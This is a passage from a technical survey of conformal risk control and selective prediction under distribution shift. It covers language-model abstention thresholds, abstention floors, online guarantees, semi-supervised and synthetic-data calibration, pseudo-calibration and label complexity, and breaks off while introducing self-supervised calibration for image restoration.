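Raising the threshold never increases the effective risk, so ordinary RCPS calibration can control it, with abstention treated as the largest prediction set. Raising the threshold can increase the emitted risk, however. If the system in the example stops answering ten questions that it would have got right, its emitted risk rises from 20% to 27%. Controlling the emitted risk therefore requires a method for non-monotone losses, usually Learn then Test.

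Several papers on language models call this procedure conformal risk control, a name that originally referred to a guarantee that holds on average over calibration sets. But these papers use confidence bounds with a failure probability $\delta$, so their guarantees hold with high probability.

If calibration is valid, the emitted risk exceeds $\alpha$ with probability at most $\delta$, even when the model is inaccurate. An emitted risk far above $\alpha$ is therefore a sign that an assumption has failed. Frequent abstention has other causes, such as an inaccurate model, a poor confidence score or too few calibration examples.

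### A new prompt

In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (July 2026) measured how well a threshold set with one prompt works with another. They used Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, and ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 four-option school science questions. The guarantee was high-probability, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. They set the threshold with a default prompt, then kept it for a prompt in formal academic language and for one that asked for explicit reasoning steps.

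| Prompt | Threshold | Questions answered | Emitted risk | Wrong answers per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | default | 87% | 0.073 | 63 |
| Formal | default | 90% | 0.078 | 70 |
| Reasoning | default | 67% | 0.203 | 137 |
| Reasoning | recalibrated | 36% | 0.067 | 24 |

The formal prompt did no harm, and recalibrating for it changed nothing. The reasoning prompt raised the emitted risk to twice the target. Recalibration lowered it to 0.067, but the system then answered little more than a third of the questions. According to Salem and colleagues, a few hundred labelled examples are enough to recalibrate.

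They say the guarantee failed because the reasoning prompt made the model spread its probability more widely. That can't be the whole explanation, because lower confidence alone would mainly make the model abstain more. The model also became less accurate. It got 137 questions in 1,000 wrong with the reasoning prompt while answering only two thirds of them, compared with about 126 wrong when it answered all of them with the default prompt. An operator without labels would have seen only that the model abstained more often, which looks like extra caution.

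We can't tell from one small model on one dataset how often a new prompt invalidates a threshold, but the result does show that the guarantee depends on the prompt as well as the model. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) build on this idea in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*. Their system is a language model that reads incoming requests and blocks malicious ones. It outputs only "block" or "allow", so there is no score to threshold, and they choose among prompts instead. One of their methods writes a fixed pool of $N$ prompts, tests each on held-out attacks at level $\delta/N$, and picks the passing prompt that lets the most harmless requests through. The guarantee again holds with high probability for i.i.d. data. At $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, a single prompt can pass by blocking 29 out of 29 attacks, and a prompt from a pool of ten can pass by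 blocking 51 out of 51, so the correction for ten prompts requires only 22 more attacks.

### Harder questions

The questions can also get harder while the prompt stays the same. Salem and colleagues calibrated on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard ARC questions, then tested on a mix in which half were hard. The emitted risk exceeded 0.1 in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B and in 32% for Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model from Meta. The average risks were only 0.099 and 0.086, so this shift did far less damage than the reasoning prompt.

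Even without a shift, Qwen3-4B's risk exceeded 0.1 in 11% of trials, although $\delta$ was 5%. The paper attributes this to a loose confidence bound, but a loose bound would make violations rarer. Part of the excess is probably noise, since each test covered only about 500 answered questions. The search may also have contributed to the excess, because it tested 100 thresholds and chose the most permissive one that passed, even if a stricter one had failed.

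Separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions removed the violations for both models. Salem and colleagues also tested a more elaborate method that uses broader groups when a small group has too little data. They found that a single threshold that let through equally few answers was about as safe for each group, so most of the protection came from answering fewer questions.

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested ten shifts on small language models that choose from a list of options. They trained a score to predict errors from several signals, and set its threshold with Learn then Test on familiar data and two other datasets. The error rate among emitted answers exceeded the 10% target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests, compared with 5 to 15 when the score was the probability of the chosen option. Their high-probability guarantee covers only the kinds of data used for calibration,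 which cannot include every possible shift, and they say that no such guarantee is possible for unseen shifts. In one of the ten shifts, for example, they removed the correct option from the list, so every answer was wrong and only complete abstention could meet the target.

### The abstention that errors force

Removing the correct option is an extreme case of a general limit, which Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calls an abstention floor. Let $\mu$ be the average loss if the system answers everything, and let $p$ be the share of questions it answers. If the emitted risk is at most $\alpha$, the answered questions contribute at most $\alpha p$ to $\mu$. The others contribute at most $1-p$, because no loss exceeds 1. Hence

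$$\mu \le \alpha p + (1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad 1-p \ge \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

Suppose a model gets 24 questions in 100 wrong and $\alpha = 0.1$. Whatever the calibration method, the system must abstain on at least 15.6% of questions to keep the error rate among its answers at or below $\alpha$. If it abstains on 16 questions and all 16 would have been wrong, 8 errors remain among 84 answers, an error rate of 9.5%.

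Reaching the floor takes a score that picks out only wrong answers. If the score is unrelated to correctness, abstaining leaves the error rate where it was, and the system has to abstain on everything. Real scores are somewhere in between. The ARC experiments without a shift show how far they can be from the ideal:

| Model | Error rate when it answers everything | Lowest possible abstention | Actual abstention |
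|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 2.9% | 15.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 8.4% | 30.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22.3% | 13.7% | 70.6% |

Gemma's errors alone would have required it to abstain on about one question in seven. It abstained on more because its score separates right from wrong answers poorly and because the small calibration set requires a safety margin. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options per question, Gemma and Qwen had error rates above 56%, and both abstained on every question at $\alpha = 0.1$. This happened without any shift between calibration and test data, because the models were too inaccurate and their scores too weak for the target.

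Kotte looked for the same problem in six models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The tasks were finding names in text, answering factual questions, answering exam questions, and extracting structured data as JSON. Under a high-probability guarantee with $\delta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, JSON extraction often passed, but none of the 157 combinations of model, dataset and score for the other tasks did. Average losses on those other tasks ranged from 0.33 to 0.80, which forces abstention on at least 26% to 78% of inputs.

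Kotte attributes the failures to this floor, but the floor requires abstention and doesn't rule out a guarantee for the remaining answers. Some of the failures may come from the search, which starts at the highest threshold that leaves at least 20 outputs and stops at the first threshold that fails. Even if no output is wrong, Kotte's version of Hoeffding's bound needs 150 outputs to pass at $\alpha = 0.1$, and the betting method needs 49. If the first threshold leaves fewer outputs than the method needs, the search ends immediately, however accurate the model is. A search that started with larger groups of outputs might have certified more.

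### Moving to another dataset

A threshold calibrated on a harder dataset is usually safe on an easier one, but it makes the system abstain more often than necessary. When Salem and colleagues moved a threshold for Llama-3.1-8B from MMLU-Pro to ARC, the system answered 29% of the questions, compared with 70% when it was calibrated on ARC itself. With 25 ARC labels, the system had to abstain on every question, because even a perfect record on 25 questions can't rule out a 10% error rate at 95% confidence. It answered 28% of the questions with 50 labels, 56% with 100 and 68% with 250, so 100 labels were enough to do better than the old threshold. Adding the MMLU-Pro examples to 500 ARC labels reduced the share of questions answered, because the harder questions kept the threshold too strict.

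The guarantee can fail when thresholds calibrated on one dataset are applied to a harder one. Kotte calibrated thresholds for name-finding on CoNLL, a set of newswire articles, and applied them to social media posts (WNUT) and Wikipedia text (Few-NERD). Kotte also applied thresholds calibrated on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, to NQ Open, a set of questions people typed into Google. The target emitted risk was 0.1.

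| Transfer | Average loss on the new data | Lowest possible abstention | Runs above target, fixed threshold | Runs above target, adaptive threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL to WNUT | 0.40–0.53 | 33–48% | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| CoNLL to Few-NERD | 0.43–0.63 | 37–59% | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| TriviaQA to NQ Open | 0.75–0.84 | 72–82% | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Both methods missed the target in 14 of 16 runs, and in the remaining runs they answered almost nothing. The fixed thresholds let through too many errors because the new data came from a different distribution, which violates the i.i.d. assumption. The models were also so inaccurate on the new data that even perfect recalibration would have left at least a third of the inputs unanswered.

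The adaptive threshold is a version of adaptive conformal inference, which controls a long-run average and has no failure probability. Kotte tried seven step sizes, all with the same result, and concludes that adaptation can't overcome infeasibility. The floor does prove that no method could meet the target while answering more than about two thirds of the inputs. But the experiment is a poor test of adaptation, because the update appears to have the wrong sign. As printed, it is

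$$\lambda_t = \lambda_{t-1} + \gamma\,(\alpha - \mathrm{eff}_t),$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the confidence required for an answer, $\gamma$ is the step size and $\mathrm{eff}_t$ is the loss, counted as zero after an abstention. A wrong answer lowers the required confidence, so the system answers more. A run of correct answers or abstentions raises it, so the system answers less. Such a rule drives the system towards answering everything or nothing, and in 12 of the 16 runs it abstained on at most 10% or at least 90% of inputs.

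Reversing the sign would not be enough to meet the target either, because the update would then steer the effective risk towards 0.1. A system that answers half the questions with an effective risk of 0.1 has an emitted risk of 0.2. In Kotte's experiment, even the effective risk was above 0.1 in 11 of the 16 runs at the main step size.

The adaptive method looked much better under a milder shift. Kotte calibrated on the first 60% of each dataset and tested on the rest, so that topics drifted as they would over time. Fixed thresholds exceeded the target in 15 of 25 configurations, and the adaptive method in only one. Kotte says these figures come from an original run and gives no recomputed ones. An earlier version of the code searched the thresholds without stopping at the first one that failed. If the original run used that version, fixed thresholds might have exceeded the target in some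 of the 15 configurations even without drift.

Kotte also tried a monitor that receives the correct answer for every question, including those the system declined to answer. It had no violations in the 16 transfers, but only because it never answered. It was useful on easier data. For example, it answered 65% of JSON inputs with no errors at a target of 0.1.

Kotte proves that if a system gets feedback only on its own answers, no method can keep the running emitted risk below $\alpha$ under arbitrary shifts unless it answers nothing. An adversary can wait for the first answer and make it wrong. The same adversary defeats a system with full feedback, which Kotte presents as a solution, because the correct answers to earlier questions don't help predict what the adversary will do next. A guarantee for the answers given must therefore restrict the shift or allow some excess over $\alpha$.

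### A guarantee at every step

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) does both. Its example is a hospital that runs its own medical model, updates it every week, and has promised that at most 5% of released answers will fail an automatic check of dosages and guidelines. The hospital must meet this limit at every moment, so meeting it on average across many hospitals or over a long period isn't enough.

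The method keeps 15 candidate thresholds and runs a betting game for each, as Xu and colleagues did for prediction sets. Only answers above the threshold change the gambler's capital, so the game tests the risk among emitted answers. A threshold becomes available once the capital in its game is large enough to rule out an unsafe failure rate, after a correction for running 15 games. The system uses the most permissive available threshold and abstains until there is one.

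With probability at least $1-2\delta$, the emitted risk stays at or below $\alpha$ plus an allowance for drift and a margin at all times. The margin shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of answers released so far. This guarantee is weaker than a strict limit at $\alpha$, especially for the first answers. It also assumes that less confident answers fail more often and that a safe threshold doesn't suddenly become unsafe.

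Khosravi and Huo tested the method on eight sets of medical, legal, financial, scientific and mathematical questions. In 480 simulated streams, the emitted risk never exceeded $\alpha$. With one target per dataset, ranging from 5% to 25%, the system answered 53% of questions on average. They set each target at the lowest level at which at least one of the methods that calibrate only once would still answer, rather than using one that a hospital or law firm had set in advance. Adaptive conformal inference exceeded the target in every run at these levels, but it isn't designed to control the emitted risk at every step.

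Khosravi and Huo also ran five tests, with four different models, in which the model continued to train during use. At targets between 15% and 40%, the system had no violations in 100 runs and answered at least half of the questions. But the 100 runs came from only five original streams, which they lengthened by replaying them in shuffled order. Shuffling mixes early and late answers, which removes much of the drift that the updates would have caused.

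The hardest test used 16 adversarial orderings of the questions. Over 160 runs, the method again had no violations, while conformal risk control had 36 and adaptive conformal inference had 135. However, the method never answered in 9 of the 16 settings, which contradicts the paper's claim that it kept answering in every setting.

The betting games use the result of the automatic check for every proposed answer, including those the system withholds. An operator who can run the check before release could block the answers that fail it. The method is therefore useful only if the result arrives too late to block an answer, or if the check takes too many resources to run on every answer. For the second case, the paper has a variant that checks only a fraction of answers.

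### Promising a minimum number of answers

A system that never answers satisfies every guarantee described so far. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, add a second requirement, that the system answer at least a share $\beta$ of the questions from the target distribution. If no threshold can be shown to meet both requirements, the method reports this and certifies nothing. The guarantee holds with high probability under covariate shift, so it assumes that the correctness of an answer to a given question doesn't change.

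The method needs labelled source questions and unlabelled target questions. It tests the emitted risk on the labelled ones with importance weights. Let $S$ be 1 if the system answers and 0 if it abstains. The emitted risk on the target is at most $\alpha$ exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\big[w(X)\,S\,(L-\alpha)\big] \le 0,$$

provided that the system answers some of the target questions. Each correct answer contributes $-\alpha$ times its weight to this average, and each wrong one $1-\alpha$ times its weight. Checking the share of answers is easier. The method counts how many target questions the system would answer, which requires neither labels nor weights.

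Kotte's floor puts a ceiling on $\beta$. If the model would get 24% of target questions wrong and $\alpha = 0.1$, nobody can promise to answer more than 84%. The true maximum is usually lower, because errors are spread over questions that look alike to the system. Liu and colleagues show that the required sample grows quickly as $\beta$ approaches this maximum. Let $s$ be the distance between them, and let $\kappa$ be how far the error rate of the least reliable answers near the maximum exceeds $\alpha$. With known weights, and up to constants and logarithms, the method needs

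$$n \approx \frac{\beta}{(\kappa s)^2}\ \text{labelled and}\quad m \approx \frac{\beta}{s^2}\ \text{unlabelled examples.}$$

Halving the distance quadruples the number of labelled and unlabelled examples needed. If $\kappa$ is 0.2, the risk test needs about 25 times as many labelled examples as the other test needs unlabelled ones.

If the user knows only an upper limit on the weights, no valid method can reliably certify both promises in every feasible case, however large the samples. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that the questions fall into groups fixed in advance, and that all questions in a group have the same weight. In an audit of 1,024 simulated settings, their method certified 583 with known weights but only 8 with estimated ones, with no violations in either case. A simpler method that treated the estimated weights as exact had statistically significant violations in 662 settings.

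They also tried a real change of dataset, from SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia articles) to NewsQA (questions about news stories), and the method certified nothing. Liu and colleagues later estimated the largest share of questions that the system could answer at the permitted risk, and it was below the required share for every combination they tested. If that estimate is right, more data would not have helped, and the operator would have needed a more accurate system, a better score or a weaker guarantee.

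## Few target labels or none: what unlabelled data can replace

After a shift, labels from the target distribution are the surest way to restore a guarantee, but each one may take an expert's time or a laboratory test. Unlabelled inputs usually cost almost nothing. A hospital with 100 labelled scans may have 10,000 unlabelled ones from the same scanner, and a model that can predict their labels. The hospital can use these predictions to reduce the number of labels it needs if it measures how much they distort the risk estimate, rather than treating them as true.

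### Guessed labels with a correction

Einbinder, Ringel and Romano (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference*, bring this idea to RCPS. For each value of $\lambda$, they estimate the risk by

$$\hat R_{PP}(\lambda) = \frac1N\sum_{\text{unlabelled}}\tilde L_j(\lambda) + \frac1n\sum_{\text{labelled}}\big(L_i(\lambda)-\tilde L_i(\lambda)\big),$$

where $L$ is the loss under the true label and $\tilde L$ is the loss of the same prediction set under the guessed label. The first term is the average loss on the $N$ unlabelled cases as if the guesses were right. The second is the average error in that loss, measured on the $n$ labelled cases. Qiu and colleagues used the same kind of correction under covariate shift, with importance weights.

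Suppose the true risk is 0.1, the losses are 0 or 1, and there are 100 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled cases. Good guesses might give a loss of 1 for four fifths of the cases where the true loss is 1, and for none of the others. Useless guesses might give a loss of 1 for 60% of cases, whatever the true loss.

| Guesses | Expected first term | Expected correction | Expected estimate | Standard deviation |
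|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (100 true labels only) | – | – | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| Good | 0.08 | +0.02 | 0.10 | 0.014 |
| Useless | 0.60 | −0.50 | 0.10 | 0.058 |

The estimate is unbiased in every row, because $\tilde L$ has the same expected value in both samples and cancels out. The quality of the guesses affects only the variance, which is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde L)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(L-\tilde L)}{n}.$$

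With many unlabelled cases the first part nearly vanishes, and the guesses help if $L-\tilde L$ varies less than $L$. With the good guesses, 100 labels are as useful as about 440 without them. The useless guesses nearly double the standard deviation, so the hospital would do better without them.

RCPS also needs an upper confidence bound, which reduces the number of labels that unlabelled data can replace. Einbinder and colleagues offer two finite-sample bounds. The first combines each labelled case with its own block of unlabelled cases to get a corrected loss, then applies the WSR betting bound to these losses. Corrected losses can lie between −1 and 2, so the largest safe stake is only a third of the usual one. The second, for losses of 0 and 1, adds an exact binomial bound on the average guessed loss to another on the share of cases where the guessed loss is 0 but the true loss is 1,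 and splits $\delta$ between them.

In the example with good guesses, if the observed shares match the expected ones, the second version gives an upper bound of 0.140 at $\delta = 0.1$, compared with 0.150 from the 100 labels alone. The bound falls only slightly, even though the standard deviation halves, because the true share of hidden misses could be about 5% even when only two appear in 100 cases.

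### ImageNet photographs and film reviews

In the first experiment, Einbinder and colleagues calibrated an ImageNet classifier at $\alpha = 0.15$ and $\delta = 0.1$. They divided 25,000 photographs into a small labelled sample and a large unlabelled one, and used the classifier's top guess, which was right about 81% of the time, as the guessed label. Both finite-sample versions met their guarantee. When labels were scarce, the binomial version gave smaller sets than either the betting version or calibration on the labels alone. With more labels, the betting version gave the smallest sets of the three. A bound based on the central limit theorem was less conservative, but with 130 labels its risk exceeded $\alpha$ in 18% of splits, more than the 10% that $\delta$ allows. Treating the guesses as true labels gave too little coverage.

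The unlabelled photographs produced this gain only by showing how often a set was empty. The same classifier built the sets and guessed the labels, and its top guess is always the first label to enter a set. The guessed loss can therefore be 1 only if the set is empty, which the random element in the scores allows. If no set had been empty, all the guessed losses would have been zero, and the estimate would have been the ordinary average over the labelled photographs.

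Guesses from a better model could be more informative. In a second test with 130 true labels, both the size of the sets and the variation in coverage fell as wrong guesses were gradually replaced with correct ones.

In the other experiment, a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, classified IMDb film reviews as favourable or not, and could stop reading once its confidence was high enough. The loss was 1 if its answer was wrong when it stopped but would have been right after the whole review. The target was a risk of 0.1 at $\delta = 0.01$ among the reviews on which it had stopped by each point in the text. This risk isn't monotone, so the search followed an order fixed in advance, as in fixed sequence testing.

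With 300 labelled reviews, half of them used to choose candidate thresholds, the betting version never let the model stop early. Even if every corrected loss were zero, it would need 141 reviews to pass, compared with 44 for the exact binomial bound on labels alone, and a review counts only if the model has already stopped on it. The binomial version let the model stop earlier than labels alone did at most points. With 4,000 labels, the betting version did better than the binomial one.

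This problem may not need labels. The guessed label appears to be the model's own answer after the full review. If so, the guessed loss is 1 whenever the early and full answers differ. The true loss can be 1 only in those cases, so the rate of disagreement, which can be measured without labels, is an upper limit on the risk. With the 150 reviews left for calibration in the smaller test, the binomial version still adds at least three percentage points to allow for hidden misses that cannot occur.

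### The labelled cases must be typical

The guarantee holds however poor the guesses are, but it requires the labelled, unlabelled and future cases to come from one distribution. A hospital that moves to a new region can meet this requirement by labelling a random sample of its new patients, but not by combining labels from the old region with scans from the new one. If wrong guesses hide a miss in 2% of all cases in the old region and 10% in the new one, the estimated miss rate will be eight percentage points too low, and more unlabelled scans won't reveal the error. Choosing cases for labelling because they are easy, or because they went to biopsy, can cause the same error. Einbinder and colleagues suggest that reweighting the losses might extend the method to covariate or label shift, but leave this to future work.

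### Synthetic examples with a guardrail

Sometimes the additional data don't come from the right distribution at all. They may be images from a generator, or records from a related task. Bashari, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *General Synthetic-Powered Inference*, use such data without assuming anything about their quality. They run an ordinary calibration method three times: on the real data at level $\alpha$, on the real data at a looser level $\alpha+\varepsilon$, and on the real and synthetic data together at level $\alpha$. The final prediction set is

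$$\mathcal{T}_{\text{real},\,\alpha} \cap \big(\mathcal{T}_{\text{pooled},\,\alpha} \cup \mathcal{T}_{\text{real},\,\alpha+\varepsilon}\big).$$

For nested sets, this means taking the $\hat\lambda$ from the pooled data and moving it, if necessary, into the range between the two values from the real data. Bad synthetic data can push $\hat\lambda$ to either end of the range but not beyond it. The final sets always contain the sets calibrated on real data at $\alpha+\varepsilon$, so their expected loss is at most $\alpha+\varepsilon$. If the synthetic data closely resemble the real data, the expected loss can approach $\alpha$.

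Bashari and colleagues prove this guarantee on average over calibration sets. If each run used RCPS, the same containment would give a high-probability guarantee at level $\alpha+\varepsilon$, because enlarging a set can't increase a monotone loss.

It also limits what synthetic data can achieve. A user who accepts a worst-case risk of $\alpha+\varepsilon$ could calibrate on the real data at that level and would never get larger sets than this method's. Good synthetic data instead make the result more stable and keep the risk closer to $\alpha$.

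They tested this on 30 ImageNet classes, with 15 real photographs and 1,000 generated images per class, $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$. Fifteen photographs are too few for conformal prediction at 5%, so calibrating on them alone returned every label. They are just enough at 7% ($\alpha + \varepsilon$), where the threshold is the highest of the 15 scores. An $\varepsilon$ below 1.25 percentage points would have made no difference, however good the generated images were.

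For the magpie class, thresholds from the real photographs at 7% varied so much that coverage fell as low as 60%. Adding the generated magpies kept coverage close to 95%. The generated Siberian huskies also looked good, but prediction sets calibrated on them alone covered only 60% of real huskies. A user could not have detected this by looking at the images, so the guardrail was necessary.

Bashari and colleagues' protein test was harder than the one by Bates and colleagues because it compared predictions with real structures. They calibrated AlphaFold2 on 10 proteins from the CASP-14 contest and withheld the predicted positions of amino acids where the model's confidence was low. The loss was the share of a protein's amino acids whose positions were reported with an error above 3 Å. The synthetic data were up to 1,000 related proteins, with AlphaFold's own error estimates in place of measured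 errors. On one protein, calibration at 5% on the real data alone withheld every position. With the synthetic data and a guardrail at 10%, the system withheld 86% of positions and had a loss of about 7%.

These figures depend on the assumption that no real protein has a loss above 0.5, and the guardrail is valid only if that holds. Conformal risk control needs the largest possible loss, which is 1, but the study used 0.5 because AlphaFold2 is usually accurate. With the correct maximum and 10 proteins, calibration at 5% would have to withhold everything, whatever the data.

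### Calibrating on the model's own guesses

Without target labels, one cannot measure a correction or set a guardrail from real target data. Pseudo-calibration instead treats the model's guesses on target inputs as true labels. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, examine how much coverage this can lose.

Each label's score is its margin, the classifier's output for that label minus its highest output for any other. Only the top guess has a positive margin. Calibrating on top guesses at $\alpha = 0.2$ sets a positive threshold that about 80% of them pass, so each prediction set contains either the top guess or nothing. The sets therefore average about 0.8 labels under any shift, and their coverage can't exceed the classifier's accuracy.

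The guarantee depends on a bounded shift. Each class must be as common in the target as in the source, and within each class the inputs may move by at most a distance $\rho$. If moving an input by one unit changes a margin by at most $G$, then

$$\text{target coverage} \ge 1-\alpha-\ell_S-G\rho.$$

Here $\ell_S$ is a loss measured on labelled source data. It is 1 for a misclassified image, 0 for an image whose true label has a margin of at least 1, and in between for a correctly classified image with a smaller margin. The set can miss the true label only if it omits the top guess, which happens with probability at most $\alpha$, or if the top guess is wrong. The loss is at least as large as the error rate, and the shift can raise the loss by at most $G\rho$. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and both $\ell_S$ and $G\rho$ equal to 0.1, the theorem guarantees 60% coverage, on average over calibration sets,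 when the user asked for 80%.

Lowering the required margin by a fixed slack $\tau$ adds more labels to the prediction set. The coverage lost to wrong guesses is then at most $H/(1+\tau/2)$, where $H$ is the average over the target data of a similar loss that keeps growing as the margin becomes more negative. If $H$ is 0.5, reducing this bound to five percentage points requires a slack of 18, which is very large compared with the margin of 1 that Siahkali and colleagues trained their networks to reach. They chose the slack in their experiment using target labels, so the experiment illustrates the effect of a larger slack but doesn't test label-free calibration.

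The practical method replaces the guesses on uncertain images with random labels. Random labels usually have poor scores, so the threshold loosens and the sets grow. Labelled source data determine how uncertain an image must be before it gets a random label. The table shows coverage and average set size for a target of 80%, after changes in contrast, brightness, position and noise.

| Images and shift | Source labels | Top guesses | Partly random labels | Target labels |
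|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, mild | 72%; 0.7 | 78%; 0.8 | 90%; 1.0 | 80%; 0.8 |
| MNIST digits, severe | 24%; 0.4 | 33%; 0.8 | 53%; 2.3 | 80%; 5.5 |
| CIFAR-10, moderate | 52%; 0.9 | 49%; 0.8 | 91%; 3.8 | 80%; 2.3 |
| CIFAR-10, severe | 30%; 0.8 | 29%; 0.8 | 78%; 4.8 | 80%; 5.1 |
| CIFAR-100, mild | 75%; 4.5 | 42%; 0.8 | 93%; 15.2 | 80%; 5.8 |

Random labels never reduce coverage compared with top guesses, and they usually raised it substantially. But the same method covered 53% in one case and 93% in another, and a user without target labels could not have known which to expect. Siahkali and colleagues express the difference between actual coverage and 80% as a gain minus a loss. Only the gain can be calculated without target labels. Across nine settings, the gain stayed between 15 and 20 percentage points, while the loss ranged from 5 to 47.

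The method also scales badly with the number of classes. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, with a coverage target of 90%, its prediction sets contained the correct class 99% of the time but included 508 of the 1,000 classes on average. Calibration with labelled target data produced sets averaging 145 classes.

### Two target distributions that look the same

No method that uses only unlabelled data can remove this uncertainty in general. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* proves this by constructing two target distributions with the same inputs but different labels.

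Suppose that 10% of target photographs form an unfamiliar group A. In one world, wolves appear in 5% of all target photographs, none of them in A. In the other, wolves appear in those same photographs and in every photograph in A. The source data and the unlabelled target photographs are identical in both worlds, so any method that uses no target labels must return the same sets in both.

If the method must cover 90% of wolves, it has to do so in the second world too, where two thirds of the wolves are in A. Even if it misses no wolf elsewhere, it must include "wolf" for at least 85% of the photographs in A. In the first world, all those inclusions are useless. They add only 0.085 labels per photograph, averaged over all photographs, but the same reasoning applies to every class that might fill A. With 18 equally plausible classes, the method must return at least 15 labels on average for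 a photograph in A to meet its coverage requirement in every possible world.

The theorem concerns coverage of each class, which is a stricter requirement than the average that RCPS controls. A similar argument applies to the average once A's share of the photographs exceeds $\alpha$. If A contains 30% of the photographs and $\alpha = 0.1$, the method must include each plausible class for at least two thirds of them. Collecting more unlabelled photographs would help describe A more precisely but would not reveal the true classes of the photographs in it.

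The paper tested the construction on 180 simulated pairs of target distributions. The label-free outputs were identical within every pair, as they had to be, and the loss of coverage or increase in set size matched the formula to within 0.006.

The limit applies only if the labels for a given input may change without restriction. The covariate shift and label shift assumptions both restrict this change, and pseudo-calibration restricts it by bounding how far inputs move within each class.

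### How many labels per class

Labelled target examples solve the problem without any such assumption. The paper proposes an audit that sets a separate threshold for each of $K$ classes, using the exact binomial bound with failure probability $\delta/(2K)$. Half of $\delta$ protects coverage, and the other half is for showing that the thresholds aren't much too loose. Until a class has enough labels, the audit includes it in every prediction set. The smallest useful number $m$ satisfies

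$$(1-\alpha)^m \le \frac{\delta}{2K}.$$

At $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this gives 74 labelled examples per class for 60 classes and 91 per class for 345 classes. The number per class grows slowly with the number of classes, but the totals are 4,440 and 31,395. A single threshold for average coverage could start to exclude labels from prediction sets after 29 labelled examples in total.

Setting accurate thresholds takes many more labels. To keep each class's coverage between the target and five percentage points above it, the paper's simple formula requires about 6,200 labels per class for 60 classes. A normal approximation to the exact calculation suggests roughly 1,500. The paper also proves that, for a fixed $\delta$ and equal numbers of labels per class, the number of labels needed must grow at least on the order of $\log K/\varepsilon^2$ for any method of setting thresholds,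 where $\varepsilon$ is now the permitted error in a threshold. In simulations with 5 to 300 classes, the number needed for a 90% success rate was between 0.8 and 2.2 times $\log(K/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ in 71 of 72 settings, and the remaining setting was inconclusive.

These counts assume that somebody can request labels class by class. If the labelled cases are a random sample of the target, it takes far more labels to get enough for the rare classes. In a simulation with 345 classes, where the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest, 59% of the classes still lacked a useful threshold after 31,395 random labels. It would take about 184,000 to have a 90% chance of getting enough for every class.

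Thresholds set from a few target labels can perform worse than thresholds set from old source labels. The paper tested this on NTU-60, a collection of motion recordings of 60 actions, with new people as the target. Separate thresholds from source data gave average coverage of 79% in the worst tenth of classes, with 4.6 labels per prediction set. Ordinary class thresholds from 19 labelled target examples per class gave only 76%, with 7.0 labels per set, and matched the source thresholds at about 42 examples per class. The high-confidence audit produced larger sets than ordinary target thresholds did, 4.4 times as large with 79 examples per class and 2.25 times as large with 149.

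Source thresholds can also fail badly. When the motion sensor changed as well, sets calibrated on the old recordings contained the right answer for only about half of the new recordings, and almost never for the worst-covered of the five actions. It was impossible to tell from the source thresholds alone which shift would be harmless.

### What takes the place of labels

| Method | Target labels | What the user must assume or accept | Guarantee |
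|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-powered risk control | some | labelled, unlabelled and future cases share one distribution | high probability, at $\alpha$ |
| Synthetic-powered inference | a few | the real sample is representative, and a risk of $\alpha+\varepsilon$ is acceptable | on average, at $\alpha+\varepsilon$ |
| Importance weighting | none | labels for a given input don't change, and the weights are accurate | high probability, at $\alpha$ |
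| Pseudo-calibration | none | class frequencies stay the same, and inputs within each class move only a limited distance | on average, with coverage below $1-\alpha$ |
| Class-by-class audit | at least 74 per class for 60 classes | the labelled cases are typical of their class | high probability, for every class |

The first two methods need fewer labels, but those labels must still come from a representative sample of the target. A hospital can get such a sample by randomly choosing patients for labelling. Importance weighting and pseudo-calibration assume a particular relationship between inputs and labels in the target, which only target labels can test. The physics of a measurement can be a better reason to do without labels. For example, if an engineer knows how much noise a camera adds, SURE can estimate the squared error of a restored photograph using only the noisy one.

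## Restoring photographs without clean originals: calibration from noisy measurements

Calibration normally compares a model's answers with the truth. In image restoration, the truth is the clean image, which is missing whenever restoration is needed. A hospital, for example, can't take a noise-free scan of a patient's brain. It could calibrate on clean images from another source with noise added by computer, but its own patients may differ from the people in those images, and the guarantee doesn't cover such a shift. Everink, Tamo Amougou and Pereyra (2025), in *Self-supervised Conformal Prediction for Uncertainty Quantification in Imaging Problems*, calibrate on the noisy images themselves.

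### The measurement model

They assume that each measurement $y$ comes from a true image $x$ in a known way:

$$y = Ax + \varepsilon.$$

Here $x$ is the list of true pixel values, and $A$ describes what the instrument does to the image before noise enters. For a noisy but sharp photograph, $A$ changes nothing. For a blurred one, $A$ replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The noise $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian and uncorrelated across the $m$ measured values, with variance $\sigma^2$ in each. The user knows $A$ and $\sigma^2$ but not $x$.

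A restoration method, such as a neural network, turns $y$ into an estimate $\hat x(y)$. The method of Everink and colleagues measures its error by

$$s(x,y) = \frac1m\,\|Ax - A\hat x(y)\|^2,$$

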